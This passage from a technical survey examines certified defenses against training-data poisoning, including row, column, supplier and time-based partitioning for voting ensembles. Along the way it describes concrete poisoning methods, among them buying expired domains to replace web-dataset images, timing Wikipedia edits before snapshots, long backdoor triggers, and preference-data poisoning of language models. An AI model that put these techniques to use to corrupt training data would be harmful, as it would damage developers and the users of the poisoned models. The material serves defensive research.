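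An attacker can get around the defense more simply by using a longer trigger. In a test of ensembles that see random subsets of a text's words, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) inserted ten trigger words into each poisoned text so that at least one would remain visible. Certifying against ten different trigger words by word hashing would take at least 20 groups, or about one word per group for an average film review. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead bases its defense against text backdoors on randomized smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of an input.

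Pei and colleagues expect word splitting to work less well for tasks such as question answering, where context is essential. Splitting by word would also do little against the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used on language models, because these were entirely new documents whose words would reach every group.

### Matching the split to the attacker

The table compares how different kinds of tampering can affect an ensemble. It assumes that a defender who splits rows hashes only each row's features, not its label, and that a defender who splits columns gives every model all the labels.

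| Tampering | Votes that can change if rows are split | Votes that can change if columns are split |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor falsified in every training row | all | 1 |
| One sensor falsified in the new input | all | 1 |
| One row inserted or removed | 1 | all |
| Every reading in one row altered | 2 | all |
| One label falsified | 1 | all |

Splitting columns is useful when an attacker controls a few sources of measurements, such as a compromised sensor, or when organizations hold different information about the same people. *VFLIP* (2024) notes that the second case is common in finance and healthcare, and that defenses designed for participants with separate sets of records are hard to apply in this setting. If one hospital supplies ten columns, the defender should put them all in the same group so that the hospital can change only one vote. If the columns were in separate groups, the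 hospital could change ten votes, the most that a certificate of 10 covers.

Splitting the data by rows suits defenses against a malicious contributor who can write whole records but only a few of them. Someone who uploads a single photograph controls all of its pixels, so a certificate that counts pixel positions does not protect against that person, even if it covers 1.25 million altered pixels in other attacks.

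Row splitting may also help in practice when there is too much poison for its certificate to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a data set of human preferences used to train a small language model, to make it insert a chosen name or topic into its answers. If that data were split into 20 partitions, nearly all of them would contain poison, so the certificate would guarantee nothing. But when the target was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against a single model and less than 2% of the time against 20 voting models.

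Row splitting can also provide some protection for the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines Deep Partition Aggregation with randomized smoothing of the input and derives a joint guarantee against tampering with training points and the input. Column splitting protects the input without randomized smoothing, but only if the attacker cannot rewrite whole rows.

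## Attacks limited to some suppliers or to a stretch of time

Splitting by rows protects against people who can submit only a few records, but someone who can post one poisoned record can often post thousands. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of about 400 million captioned images. Anyone training on it must download the images from the original websites, and some of those sites' domain names have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain can put new images at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 images.

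A certificate that counts points cannot realistically cover this attack. Under a content hash, 40,000 altered images count as 80,000 changes, so the defender would need at least 160,000 partitions with about 2,500 images each.

User accounts have the same problem. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that an attacker can always post more poisoned items online and can pose as many users. *FLCert* uses a data set of posts by 80,000 Reddit users, who wrote an average of 247 posts each. If a content hash divided 247 posts by one user among 50 partitions, nearly every partition would receive at least one.

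### Keeping each unit in one partition

The defender can instead choose a larger unit of attack, such as a user, a website or a month, and send all the data from one unit to the same partition. In the simplest version, the defender hashes the name of the unit instead of the content of the point x:

$$\text{partition of } x = h(\text{unit of } x) \bmod k$$

An attacker who tampers with u units can insert, remove or alter any number of points in them, but those points belong to at most u partitions, so at most u votes can change. A certificate of 9 therefore holds against tampering with up to nine units.

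If the votes are the same, this rule's guarantee against individual changes is at least as strong as a content hash's. Nine points belong to at most nine units, so the certificate for nine units also covers nine inserted or removed points. It covers nine altered points too, compared with four under a content hash, because an altered point stays with its unit.

The proof requires that tampering with one unit cannot move another unit's data. If one hospital can submit records in another's name, both count as compromised. Similarly, if 40 honest websites republish a false story from one news agency, that agency has effectively tampered with 41 suppliers, including itself.

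The number of units also limits the number of useful partitions. Another data set in *FLCert* contains movement data from 30 smartphone users. A defender who keeps each user's data together can supply data to at most 30 base models, so the certificate cannot exceed 15 users. Hashing 30 users into 30 partitions would leave about 11 partitions empty. If the list of users is fixed and trusted, the defender can avoid empty partitions by assigning users to partitions in turn.

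### What a certificate for suppliers covers

*FLCert* applies this rule to federated learning, in which the suppliers are clients such as phones. It certified 81% accuracy on MNIST with 1,000 clients in 500 groups, even if 100 clients were malicious. Each client had an equal share of the training images, so those 100 held about 6,000 images. With the same number of groups, a certificate that counted images could have covered at most 250 images. *FLCert*'s guarantee also covers clients that ignore their data and send the server false model updates.

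Fake accounts weaken this guarantee. *FLCert* notes that one powerful computer can simulate many smartphones, and each simulated phone counts as a separate malicious client under the paper's certificate. If the certificate covers up to nine malicious clients, ten fake accounts may be enough to change the prediction.

The server assigns each client a user ID that the client cannot change, so a client cannot move to another group. The server should base the ID on something that belongs to the client alone, such as a verified phone number, because a running counter has the same weakness for clients as for rows.

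It helps to count suppliers by something that is hard to fake. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) argues for training only on cryptographically signed data from known sources. A signature shows that the data came from the holder of a particular key, but not that the holder is honest or that two keys belong to different people, so someone still has to check identities before issuing keys.

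For images from the web, the defender can assign each image to a model by hashing its domain name. If a domain costs $10 a year, an attacker with $60 can buy six, and a certificate of 9 covers all six no matter how many of the 40,000 images they host. An attacker with $1,000 could buy 100, which is too many for an ensemble of 50 models. The defender should hash the registered domain, because hashing each subdomain separately would let an attacker influence several models' votes by buying one domain.

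Counting sources may also help defenses that do not use voting. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studies linear models whose training limits the influence of any single data point. Under certain assumptions about the honest data, an attacker can still steer such a model to any chosen result if it has at least

$$169 \times \left(\frac{\text{honest points}}{\text{poisoned points}}\right)^2$$

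parameters. With 100 honest points for every poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. If the attacker posts ten times as much poison, it falls to about 17,000. Hoang also discusses source-based learning, which keeps each source's data separate and counts honest and poisoning sources. An attacker then gains nothing in this count by posting more from the same source.

### Suppliers of different sizes and kinds

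Keeping each supplier's data together can make the partitions very uneven. Suppose 100 hospitals supply records for 20 base models, and one hospital holds half of the records. The model that receives this hospital's data trains on slightly more than half of the records, while the others train on about 2.5% each. Each model still has one vote, so 19 of the 20 votes come from models trained on little data.

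One remedy is to keep at most 1,000 records from each hospital, for example those with the smallest hash values. This is valid because the records kept from each hospital depend only on that hospital's own records, but it discards data.

Alternatively, the defender can divide the large hospital's records among four partitions. That hospital can then change four votes, so a certificate of 9 covers the large hospital and five others, or nine hospitals that don't include it. The defender should decide which hospitals to divide before seeing their data. Otherwise, a small hospital could influence more votes by submitting thousands of invented records.

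Suppliers may also hold different kinds of data. *CARVY-FL* tested an extreme case in which the ten MNIST digits were split into five pairs and each of 100 clients had images of only one pair. A random group of five clients has only about a 4% chance of covering all ten digits. About a third of such groups have no examples of a given digit, so models trained on their data cannot learn to recognize it.

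With 20 groups and 50 training images per client, hashing certified more than 80% accuracy against up to two malicious clients. Putting one client of each type in each group raised that limit to five. For 60% accuracy, the limit was three with hashing and nine with one client of each type per group. Without malicious clients, the two ensembles were about equally accurate, at 89.7% and 90.2% respectively.

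*CARVY-FL* infers each client's type from a model update, which a malicious client can manipulate. A safer version might be possible for hospitals. If a trusted register lists their specialties, the defender can use the register to mix hospitals with different specialties without looking at the submitted data.

### Earliness and duration

A defender can also measure an attack in units of time. An attacker may be able to create unlimited accounts today, but cannot use them to post something last year. Wang and Feizi therefore limit only the dates of the points an attacker inserts or removes, not their number.

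They divide time into periods, such as months, and give every point a birth date, the period in which it became available for collection. If $t_{\text{end}}$ is the last period of data collection, and $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the earliest and latest birth dates among the inserted and removed points, then

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1$$

$$\text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1$$

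Suppose collection ends in month 12 and an attacker poisons months 9 and 10. The earliness is 12 − 9 + 1 = 4, because the attack began in the fourth-to-last month. The duration is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2. The table compares this attack with three others.

| Poisoned months | Earliness | Duration | Number of poisoned months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

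The last attack leaves months 4 to 9 clean, but they still count toward its duration, so two short attacks far apart count as one long attack.

A limit on earliness makes sense when the attacker started recently. The Poison Fountain project, for example, began recruiting website owners in January 2026. If a developer stopped collecting data in June 2026, any poison from that campaign would have an earliness of at most six months. A limit on duration makes sense when someone is likely to discover the attack and stop it, as when a company audits its contributors every two months.

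The duration of an attack is never greater than its earliness, so a prediction that survives every attack with a duration of up to four months also survives every attack with an earliness of up to four months.

Wang and Feizi argue that both measures are closely tied to how hard an attack is. Their argument is most convincing when someone is looking for poison. Otherwise, an attacker who owns an obscure website can use a script to post poison every month for years, with little more work than posting it once.

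"Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning" proposes temporal aggregation, in which models trained on data from different periods vote on each prediction. Like every guarantee based on time, its guarantee depends on correct records of when each sample was collected.

### When the date can be wrong

Wang and Feizi assume that the attacker cannot set birth dates directly. If an attack starts in month 9 and ends in month 10, every point the attacker inserts or removes must have a birth date in one of those months. The attacker can still choose when to act within that period.

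This is plausible for the news headlines on which they test their defense. Someone might get a poisoned headline published in the online newspaper HuffPost but could not give it a false publication date. The owner of a personal website, however, can enter any date.

Wang and Feizi suggest several sources of birth dates, including the upload date on a website and the date the defender first saw the item. These can give very different results. In the table, collection ends in month 12. In the middle column, the defender downloads everything at the end and trusts the dates given by the websites or by a list of addresses. In the last column, the defender collects data every month and keeps a copy of each item, dated when it was first seen.

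| What the attacker does | Effect with claimed dates | Effect with stored copies |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads a page in month 10 and dates it month 3 | Poison in month 3 | Poison in month 10 |
| Edits a page from month 3 in month 10 | Poison in month 3 | Old copy unchanged, new version in month 10 |
| Buys an expired domain in month 10 and replaces images from month 3 | Poison in month 3 | Old copies unchanged, new images in month 10 |
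| Deletes a post from month 3 in month 10 | Post missing from month 3 | Old copy unchanged |
| Blocks a clean post in month 9 and uploads it in month 10 | Post moves from month 9 to month 10 | Post moves from month 9 to month 10 |

With claimed dates, the first four actions violate the assumption, because an attacker who starts in month 10 changes the data for month 3. The formula gives an earliness of 10. A guarantee against attacks with an earliness of up to 3 would not cover any of these actions, even though the attacker started only three months before the end.

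Attacks that delete data are easy to overlook because they add nothing to the dataset. The formulas count a removed post at its own birth date, no matter when the attacker removes it. Storing a copy of the post solves this only if the defender keeps the copy, and a company that honors requests to erase data may have to delete a copy from month 3 because of a request in month 10.

Blocking and re-uploading a clean post is consistent with the assumption. It counts as a removal in month 9 and an insertion in month 10. The attacker has to be active in both months, so the earliness is 4 and the duration is 2.

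Removing duplicates can let an attacker change an earlier month's data, even with stored copies. If the defender keeps only the latest copy of each text, an attacker can remove an article from month 3 by reposting it in month 10. Keeping the earliest copy prevents this. Labels also need dates. If a malicious worker labels an old photograph in month 10, the labeled example should be dated month 10.

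Using the date first seen never makes poison look older than it is, which protects guarantees about earliness, but it can make poison look newer and so lengthen an attack's measured duration. If an attacker publishes twelve pages in one day and a web crawler finds one of them each month for a year, the attack has a duration of twelve months.

### How long attackers have in practice

Carlini and colleagues measured how easily attackers could exploit such gaps in real web data. Their measurements, mostly from 2021 to 2023, cover attacks on lists of web addresses and on snapshots of Wikipedia.

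When a data set is a list of web addresses, an attacker's opportunity lasts from when the list's makers first see an image until someone downloads it for training, which can be years later. The table shows how much of several data sets was on expired domains.

| Data set | Release | Share of data on expired domains |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% |
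| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% |

Even new lists were vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Carlini and colleagues also bought some of the expired domains and logged more than 800 data set downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack on the two data sets they checked.

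Replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, was enough to make an image model trained on that copy misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

One recommended defense is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image with its address, so that anyone who downloads the image can check whether it has changed. At least six data sets now include such hashes. But many images change for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals exactly.

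Discarding every image that fails the check would stop an attacker from inserting poison, but not from removing clean data. The new owner of an expired domain could get old images discarded by changing them. Under the temporal model, this counts as tampering with the period in which the images first appeared. Only stored copies prevent both insertion and removal, and many data sets do not include them because of storage costs, privacy or copyright.

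An attacker has much less time on Wikipedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on official snapshots, which the English Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. A malicious edit stays in the snapshot permanently if it is online when the snapshot program copies the article. The program copies articles in a predictable order, which Carlini and colleagues estimated would let an attacker time an edit to within about an hour of the copying. About 32% of the edits that editors later undid stayed online longer than that.

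From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did nothing else to stop it. Limits on how fast one person can edit would probably reduce this share. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

This attack shows why it is useful to measure an attack by its duration. It could affect far more articles than a certificate for individual points could cover, but it would take only about a day, so it would count as lasting one month. The defender would have to date each version of an article by the first snapshot that contained it. If the defender used the article's creation date instead, the poison could appear to be many years old.

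However, an attacker could return just before every snapshot for a year. The attack's duration would then be twelve months, even though each edit needed to last only about an hour. Holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would make this harder. Carlini and colleagues found that editors undid about 50% of the malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

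### Attackers limited to some tasks or rounds

Some developers update a single model as new data arrives instead of training separate models. In continual learning, the model learns a series of tasks, such as recognizing one group of animals and then another, usually without seeing the earlier data again. Researchers in this field often assume that the attacker can poison only a limited number of tasks.

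When a model learns tasks one after another, poisoning a single task can do lasting damage. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, consider an attacker who can change one task's data but cannot see the model or the other tasks. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and corrupted the images in one task with standard distortions such as blurring. The model became less accurate on classes it learned before and after the attack. When they trained a model on all ten classes at once, the same corrupted images did not affect accuracy on the other classes.

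Pawlak and colleagues also note that a supplier who could never provide a large share of an ordinary training set might provide all the data for one small task. Many filters would then fail because they assume most of the data is clean. The defense Pawlak and colleagues propose saves a copy of the model before each task and restores it if a test after training detects poison.

Damage from poisoning can also fade as training continues. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) found that when attackers poisoned only the first 120 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the model recovered during later clean rounds. Poisoning later rounds did more damage, but attackers who started too late had little effect. The difference from continual learning may be that later federated rounds train on the same classes again, so the model can relearn them.

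In a voting ensemble, poisoned data from one month has a lasting effect on the model trained on it but does not affect models trained only on other months. A short attack is therefore easier to contain than in a single model that keeps learning.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines how many poisoned tasks a continually updated model can tolerate. It studies methods that limit how much each new task can change the model. If an attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and can shift the data in a consistent direction, no such method can guarantee that the model's error will approach its minimum.

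If the number of poisoned tasks K stays fixed while the total number of tasks T grows, a defense can succeed. Hu and Duan compare the model's two latest updates and discard both if they differ too much, because the test cannot tell which task was poisoned. For linear models and falsified labels, they prove that the excess error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{K^2}{T}$$

for a given risk of false alarms. Twice as many poisoned tasks require four times as many tasks overall to keep the same bound. If the attacker always poisons a tenth of the tasks, the expression becomes T/100, which grows without limit. In experiments on two image data sets, the defense detected every attack when 10 of 100 tasks were poisoned.

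Unlike duration, K does not depend on when the attacks happen. If an attacker poisons only the first and last of 100 tasks, K is 2 but the duration is 100. The guarantee also differs in that it bounds the model's overall error rather than certifying individual predictions.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) sets no limit on the length of the attack. The model learns from one data point at a time, and each point has a fixed chance, such as 1%, of coming from the attacker. An example might be a chatbot that learns from users' feedback when a few users are malicious. The paper derives limits on the average long-run harm and calculates them for two simple tasks, estimating an average and separating two classes with a linear model.

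Bose and colleagues consider an attacker who can watch the model learn and adjust the poison in response. They contrast this attacker with Wang and Feizi's, who they say poisons the data in one shot. This difference alone does not invalidate a voting ensemble's certificate, which covers every poisoned data set within the stated limits, however the attacker chose it.

An attack's duration can exceed the time the attacker was active if the model influences the honest data. Suppose an attacker poisons months 9 and 10, and a chatbot trained on that data gives false answers that honest users repeat online in months 11 and 12. Wang and Feizi compare the poisoned data with what the defender would have collected without the attack, so these posts also count as tampering, and the duration is four months instead of two.

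## Splitting by collection time: the certificates and what they cost

In temporal aggregation, the defense proposed by Wang and Feizi, each base model trains on data from a short stretch of time and only the latest models vote. The defender chooses the base coverage, n, which is the number of consecutive periods each base model trains on, and the aggregation size, k, which is the number of models that vote. Suppose the periods are months, month 12 has just ended, n is 2 and k is 5. The five voters are the models trained on months 7–8, 8–9, 9–10, 10–11 and 11–12. When month 13 ends, the defender trains a new model on months 12–13, and the model for months 7–8 stops voting. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, the class with the most votes wins, ties go to the class with the smaller index, and training has to be repeatable.

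Updating takes little compute because each new period requires training only one model. A content hash would spread a new month of data across all the partitions, so the defender would have to retrain all k models to use it.

### The certificate for earliness

An attack with an earliness of t tampers only with data from the last t periods. No base model trains on data collected after its own last period, so only the newest t models can have trained on poisoned data.

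Let $O_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class c among the oldest k − t voting models. The prediction survives every attack with an earliness of up to t if, for every rival class c′,

$$O_c \;\geq\; O_{c'} + t + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$$

In the worst case, all of the newest t models vote for c′. The condition means that c still has at least as many votes as c′, and at least one more if c′ would win a tie.

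The base coverage n does not appear in this condition, so the certificate would hold even if each model trained on everything collected up to its last period.

### The certificate for duration

An attack with a duration of t can happen at any time, but all its poison lies within t consecutive periods. Suppose these are periods p to p + t − 1. The earliest model that uses any of this data is the one whose last period is p. The latest is the one whose first period is p + t − 1, and that model's last period is p + t + n − 2. The attack can therefore reach at most

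$$w = t + n - 1$$

consecutive models. In the example with n = 2, poison in months 9 and 10 reaches three models, those for months 8–9, 9–10 and 10–11.

The defender does not know when the attack happened, so the certificate has to cover every block of w consecutive voting models. For a given block, let $R_c$ be the number of votes for c from the models outside it. The prediction survives every attack with a duration of up to t if, for every block and every rival c′,

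$$R_c \;\geq\; R_{c'} + w + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$$

The voting models that an attack reaches always fit inside one of these blocks, and c wins even if the whole block votes for c′. If w is k or more, the block contains every voter and the defender can certify nothing.

As with the basic method, both certificates also apply when the defender's data may already contain poison, because undoing an attack changes data from the same periods as the attack did.

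For short attacks far apart, the defender can use the general theorem of Gosch and colleagues. One poisoned period can affect up to n models, so the spread is n. The prediction stays the same if an attacker tampers with any r periods, as long as n × r is at most half the vote margin, rounded down.

### A vote among seven models

Suppose seven models, each trained on one month, vote A, A, A, A, A, B, A from oldest to newest, and ties go to A. The table shows what happens if every model an attack reaches votes for B.

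| Months poisoned | Votes that cannot change | Worst result, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 and 7 | A, A, A, A | 4 to 3 |
| 4, 5, 6 and 7 | A, A, A | 3 to 4 |
| 1 and 2 | A, A, A, B, A | 4 to 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, A, B, A | 3 to 4 |
| 1 and 4 | A, A, A, B, A | 4 to 3 |

The prediction therefore survives any attack with an earliness of up to 3 or a duration of up to 2. It also survives tampering with any two months, even if they are not adjacent, because the vote margin is 6 − 1 = 5 and half of that rounds down to 2.

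If each model had trained on two months of data and the votes were the same, the certified earliness would still be 3, because poison from the last three months can reach only the three newest models. The certified duration would fall to 1, because poison in one month would reach two models, while poison in two adjacent months would reach three, which could be enough to change the prediction.

The certified earliness depends on which model disagrees. Here the vote for B comes from one of the three newest models, so an attacker who controls all three gains only two votes. If the vote for B had come from the oldest model instead, the attacker would gain three votes and B would win 4 to 3, so the certified earliness would be only 2.

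With more models, the position of the dissenting votes can also affect the certified duration. In each row of the next table, ten models with n = 1 vote 8 to 2 for A, and ties go to A.

| Votes, oldest to newest | Certified earliness | Certified duration | Any separate months |
|---|---|---|---|
| B B A A A A A A A A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A A A A A A A A B B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A A A B A A B A A A | 4 | 4 | 3 |

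Dissenting votes from models trained on recent data help against recent attacks, because the attacker gains nothing by poisoning models that already disagree with the majority. Spreading the dissenting votes out over time helps against attacks of limited duration. In the last row, every run of four models includes at least one that already votes for B, so a four-month attack can switch at most three votes to B.

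Wang and Feizi's published condition is slightly stricter than necessary because it assumes w changed votes even when an attack starts so late that it can affect fewer than w voting models. It would certify a duration of only 3 in the last row.

### Choosing the base coverage and the number of voters

If all k models agree and ties go to their class, the certified earliness is k/2, rounded down. The certified duration is

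$$\lfloor k/2 \rfloor - n + 1$$

With 24 monthly models, the maximum certified duration is 12 months if each model trains on one month of data, 10 if it trains on three, 7 if it trains on six, and only 1 if it trains on twelve. For the same votes, each additional month of training data per model lowers the certified duration by one month. An additional month is worth including only if it makes the models agree more often.

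A larger k raises both limits but adds older models to the vote. With n = 1 and k = 24, the models' training data is one to 24 months older than the inputs they classify, and 12.5 months older on average. Using only the latest eight models would reduce the average to 4.5 months, but no certificate could then exceed four months.

The length of a period also matters. With monthly periods, an attack on January 31 and February 1 takes two days but has a duration of two months.

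### The headline benchmark

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on HuffPost headlines, which a model has to sort into the newspaper's categories, such as politics or travel. The data set contains 191,939 headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017, an average of 2,703 a month.

The test simulates a company that updates its classifier every month. To classify a given month's headlines, the defender may use only data from earlier months. Wang and Feizi number the months from 0 and begin testing at month 36, February 2015, so that there is always enough earlier data, which leaves 91,329 test headlines. They report the share of these headlines that the ensemble classifies correctly and certifies against an attack of a given earliness or duration.

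Wang and Feizi used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model related to BERT, to turn each headline into a list of numbers, then trained a linear classifier on these numbers for each base model. All the base models share RoBERTa, so the certificates do not cover poison in RoBERTa's training data.

A single classifier was 54.09% accurate when trained on the latest month of headlines and slightly less accurate, at 53.15%, when trained on the latest twelve months, presumably because the older headlines were less like the new ones. Short base coverage also gives the best certificates for duration, so it is the natural choice here.

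With n = 1 and k = 24, temporal aggregation certified a sizable share of predictions against attacks with an earliness of about 8 to 11 months and a duration of about 6 to 9 months. The maximum for both is 12. To certify a duration of 9 months, the winning category needs a lead of about 18 votes, so roughly 19 to 21 of the 24 models must agree. Many headlines are apparently easy enough that models trained on different months agree on their category.

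These certificates don't limit the number of poisoned headlines. If a prediction is certified against a duration of six months, an attacker could replace every headline published in six months, about 16,000 on average, without changing the prediction. Splitting the data by content hash would take at least 64,000 partitions to certify against the same attack, which is about the number of headlines published in 24 months.

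However, one data set is limited evidence. The headlines all come from a single English-language newspaper, and the classifiers get almost half of them wrong even without an attack. A linear classifier on pretrained features also needs far less data than a neural network trained from scratch, so the results provide little evidence about whether one month of data would be enough for such a network.

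### What old models cost the vote

Most HuffPost categories were active in only some of the 71 months. Suppose the newspaper started a category five months ago, and 24 models, each trained on one month of data, vote on a new headline in it. At most five of them were trained on examples of the category, so at least 19 cannot vote for it. The category can win only if no other category gets more than five of those 19 votes. Voting therefore limits the influence of recent data in much the same way whether the data comes from a new category or an attack.

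Older data helped with some headline categories and hurt with others, and language models show a similar pattern. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on 114 successive monthly collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In one version, each month's training used only that month's pages. In another, it used equal amounts from every month so far. The table shows how well the models predicted text from later months, compared with a model trained on all 114 months. Lower numbers are better.

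| Text | New month only | Equal amounts from all months so far |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, first released in 2016 | 0.175 | 0.238 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.142 | 0.176 |
| Documentation for NumPy, first released in 1995 | 0.065 | 0.041 |
| Mathematics answers on Stack Exchange | 0.013 | −0.022 |

Older pages helped with mathematics and a long-established programming library but hurt with subjects that change quickly. A temporal ensemble would probably show the same pattern, so a long voting window suits a classifier of mathematical questions better than a classifier of news.

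Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect of age more directly. They trained a separate language model with 411 million parameters on each year of three web data sets, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. Then they tested every model on every year. To allow for years whose text is harder to predict, they subtracted the loss (prediction error) of the model trained on the test year itself:

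$$\Delta L(s, t) = L(s, t) - L(t, t)$$

The excess loss of a model trained on data from year s and tested on data from year t grew smoothly as the two years moved apart, with no age at which a model suddenly became useless. The loss was larger when a model trained on an earlier year predicted a later one than the other way round. All the voters in temporal aggregation predict data from later than their training data, which is the less favorable direction.

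The smooth decline suggests that a window of one or two years lowers performance much less than a window of ten. But some changes in the data come from how it is collected. In 2017, Common Crawl began covering many more websites, and the number of sites in the three data sets doubled or tripled. Models trained on data from before and after such a change may disagree more often, which shrinks the vote margin even without an attack.

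In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained a language model on a fixed number of labeled examples to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities. Taking all the examples from the latest year gave an average of 2.63 percentage points higher accuracy in the next year than sampling from all earlier years. This agrees with the main result that recent data can be worth more than a larger range of old data. Models pretrained on only the last five years of web text usually predicted the next year's general web text and medical papers better than models pretrained on all earlier years, but there was no clear difference on arXiv papers.

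### Waiting instead of voting

A simpler option for a defender worried only about recent attacks is to leave out the newest data. A model trained only on data at least eight months old is immune to every attack with an earliness of up to 8, whatever the model predicts and however much poison the attacker inserts.

A delayed vote is at least as strong as the earliness certificate. With 24 voters, a prediction certified against an earliness of 8 needs a lead of at least eight votes among the 16 oldest models, so those 16 would have made the same prediction on their own. An attack in the last eight months could not have affected them. A delayed vote among the 16 therefore certifies all these predictions and possibly others.

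A defender who waits can never use the new data. Temporal aggregation lets the newest models decide close votes, which may improve accuracy on new topics, although such predictions have small certificates or none. Waiting also does not help against a short attack that happened two years ago, so the certificate for duration is the stronger argument for temporal aggregation.

### Language models trained on separate periods

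Some recent language models are already trained on data divided by time, mainly to avoid using information from after a given date. Their results show how much accuracy a large temporal ensemble might lose, but their developers did not test them against poisoning.

In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six 480-million-parameter models from scratch, each on web pages collected in a different two-year period, from 2013–2014 to 2023–2024. When a question has a date, the system leaves out any model trained on later data. On tests where the date did not matter, Faro and colleagues compared the combination of all six with a single model of the same design trained on all 100 billion tokens.

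| Version | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| One model trained on all periods | 52.5% |
| Single-period models, on average | 47.8% |
| Best single-period model on each test | 49.5% |
| Six models with equal weights | 49.3% |
| Six models with learned weights | 49.6% |
| Six models with learned weights and further joint training | 49.6% |

Dividing the data lowered the average model's performance by 4.7 percentage points, and combining the six models with equal weights recovered about a third of that. The remaining loss of 3.2 points is moderate for an ensemble whose members each trained on 9% to 25% of the data. With monthly periods, each model would get a much smaller share, and the loss would probably be larger.

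The learned weights improved the score by only 0.3 points and would invalidate a simple certificate, so a defender would do better to keep the equal weights. Faro and colleagues trained the network that sets the weights on data from all the periods, so one poisoned period could change the influence of every model. In the version with joint training, each model also adjusted to the outputs of the others.

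Even the version with equal weights does not count votes. It averages the probabilities that the models assign to each possible next token. One poisoned model out of six can lower the leading token's average probability by up to one sixth and raise a rival's by up to one sixth. The leading token is therefore safe against r poisoned periods if its lead in average probability is more than

$$\frac{2r}{6}$$

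A lead of one third or less gives no certificate, and language models often spread their probability over many plausible tokens, which makes the leads smaller. If each model voted for its most likely token instead, the leads would usually be larger, but the system would lose the finer information in the probabilities.

With only six models, even a unanimous vote could certify against poisoning in at most three periods. Those periods cover six years of data, but an attacker active for one week in each of four periods would exceed the certificate.

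The dates in *TiMoE* show when a crawler collected a page, not when someone wrote it, so each period also contains older text. A brief attack can therefore look long, because if an attacker posts a page once and leaves it online, a crawler may collect it again in every later period. Li and colleagues remove duplicates only within each month in *TiC-LM*, partly because an updated page may differ from the old one in a few important facts. A defender could keep only the first copy of each page, but then an attacker's page might cause the defender to discard an honest copy that appears months later. Losing that copy doesn't weaken the earliness certificate, which already assumes that every model from the start of the attack onward may be poisoned, but it can lengthen the attack's duration.

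### Models that build on earlier ones

Economists have trained language models on text from before a given date to test forecasts fairly. A model that has read about the 2020 pandemic would have an unfair advantage in "predicting" share prices from 2019 news. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a model from scratch for each year, using about 100 billion tokens per model. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) also produces yearly models and reports that their accuracy on standard tests is within a few percentage points of that of leading open-weight models.

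*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) uses less compute by starting each year's model from the previous year's and continuing training on the new data. Its ChronoGPT series covers 1999 to 2024.

Such a series could support a certificate for earliness but not for duration. If the ChronoGPT models for 2015 to 2024 voted, poison from 2023 and 2024 could affect only the two newest, since the others finished training before the attack. If all ten agreed and ties went to their answer, the certificate would cover an earliness of up to five years. But poison from 2015 alone could affect all ten, because each later model starts from the previous one's weights. The same applies if each new model mixes in old data. Li and colleagues found that this kind of continued training could match repeated training from scratch on general web text with 62% less computation. A defender who needs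 a certificate for duration has to do without that reduction.

The certificate for earliness also requires that no later data influence an older model in any other way. Researchers who want to keep out future information have to take the same precaution. Li and colleagues, for example, left out a standard quality filter because its makers had trained it on data from every month. An attacker who poisoned the latest month could use such a filter to change which pages the defender keeps for all the earlier months.

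### Attackers who outlast the window

An attacker who can wait long enough will exceed any temporal certificate. With 24 monthly models and n = 1, poisoning 13 months gives the attacker a majority of the votes, even if the models would otherwise all agree.

A certificate for earliness also applies only to the model in use when the defender calculates it. An attack that began in March has an earliness of 3 at the end of May and 12 at the end of the following February. If the attack continues, a prediction that was safe in May might no longer be safe in February.

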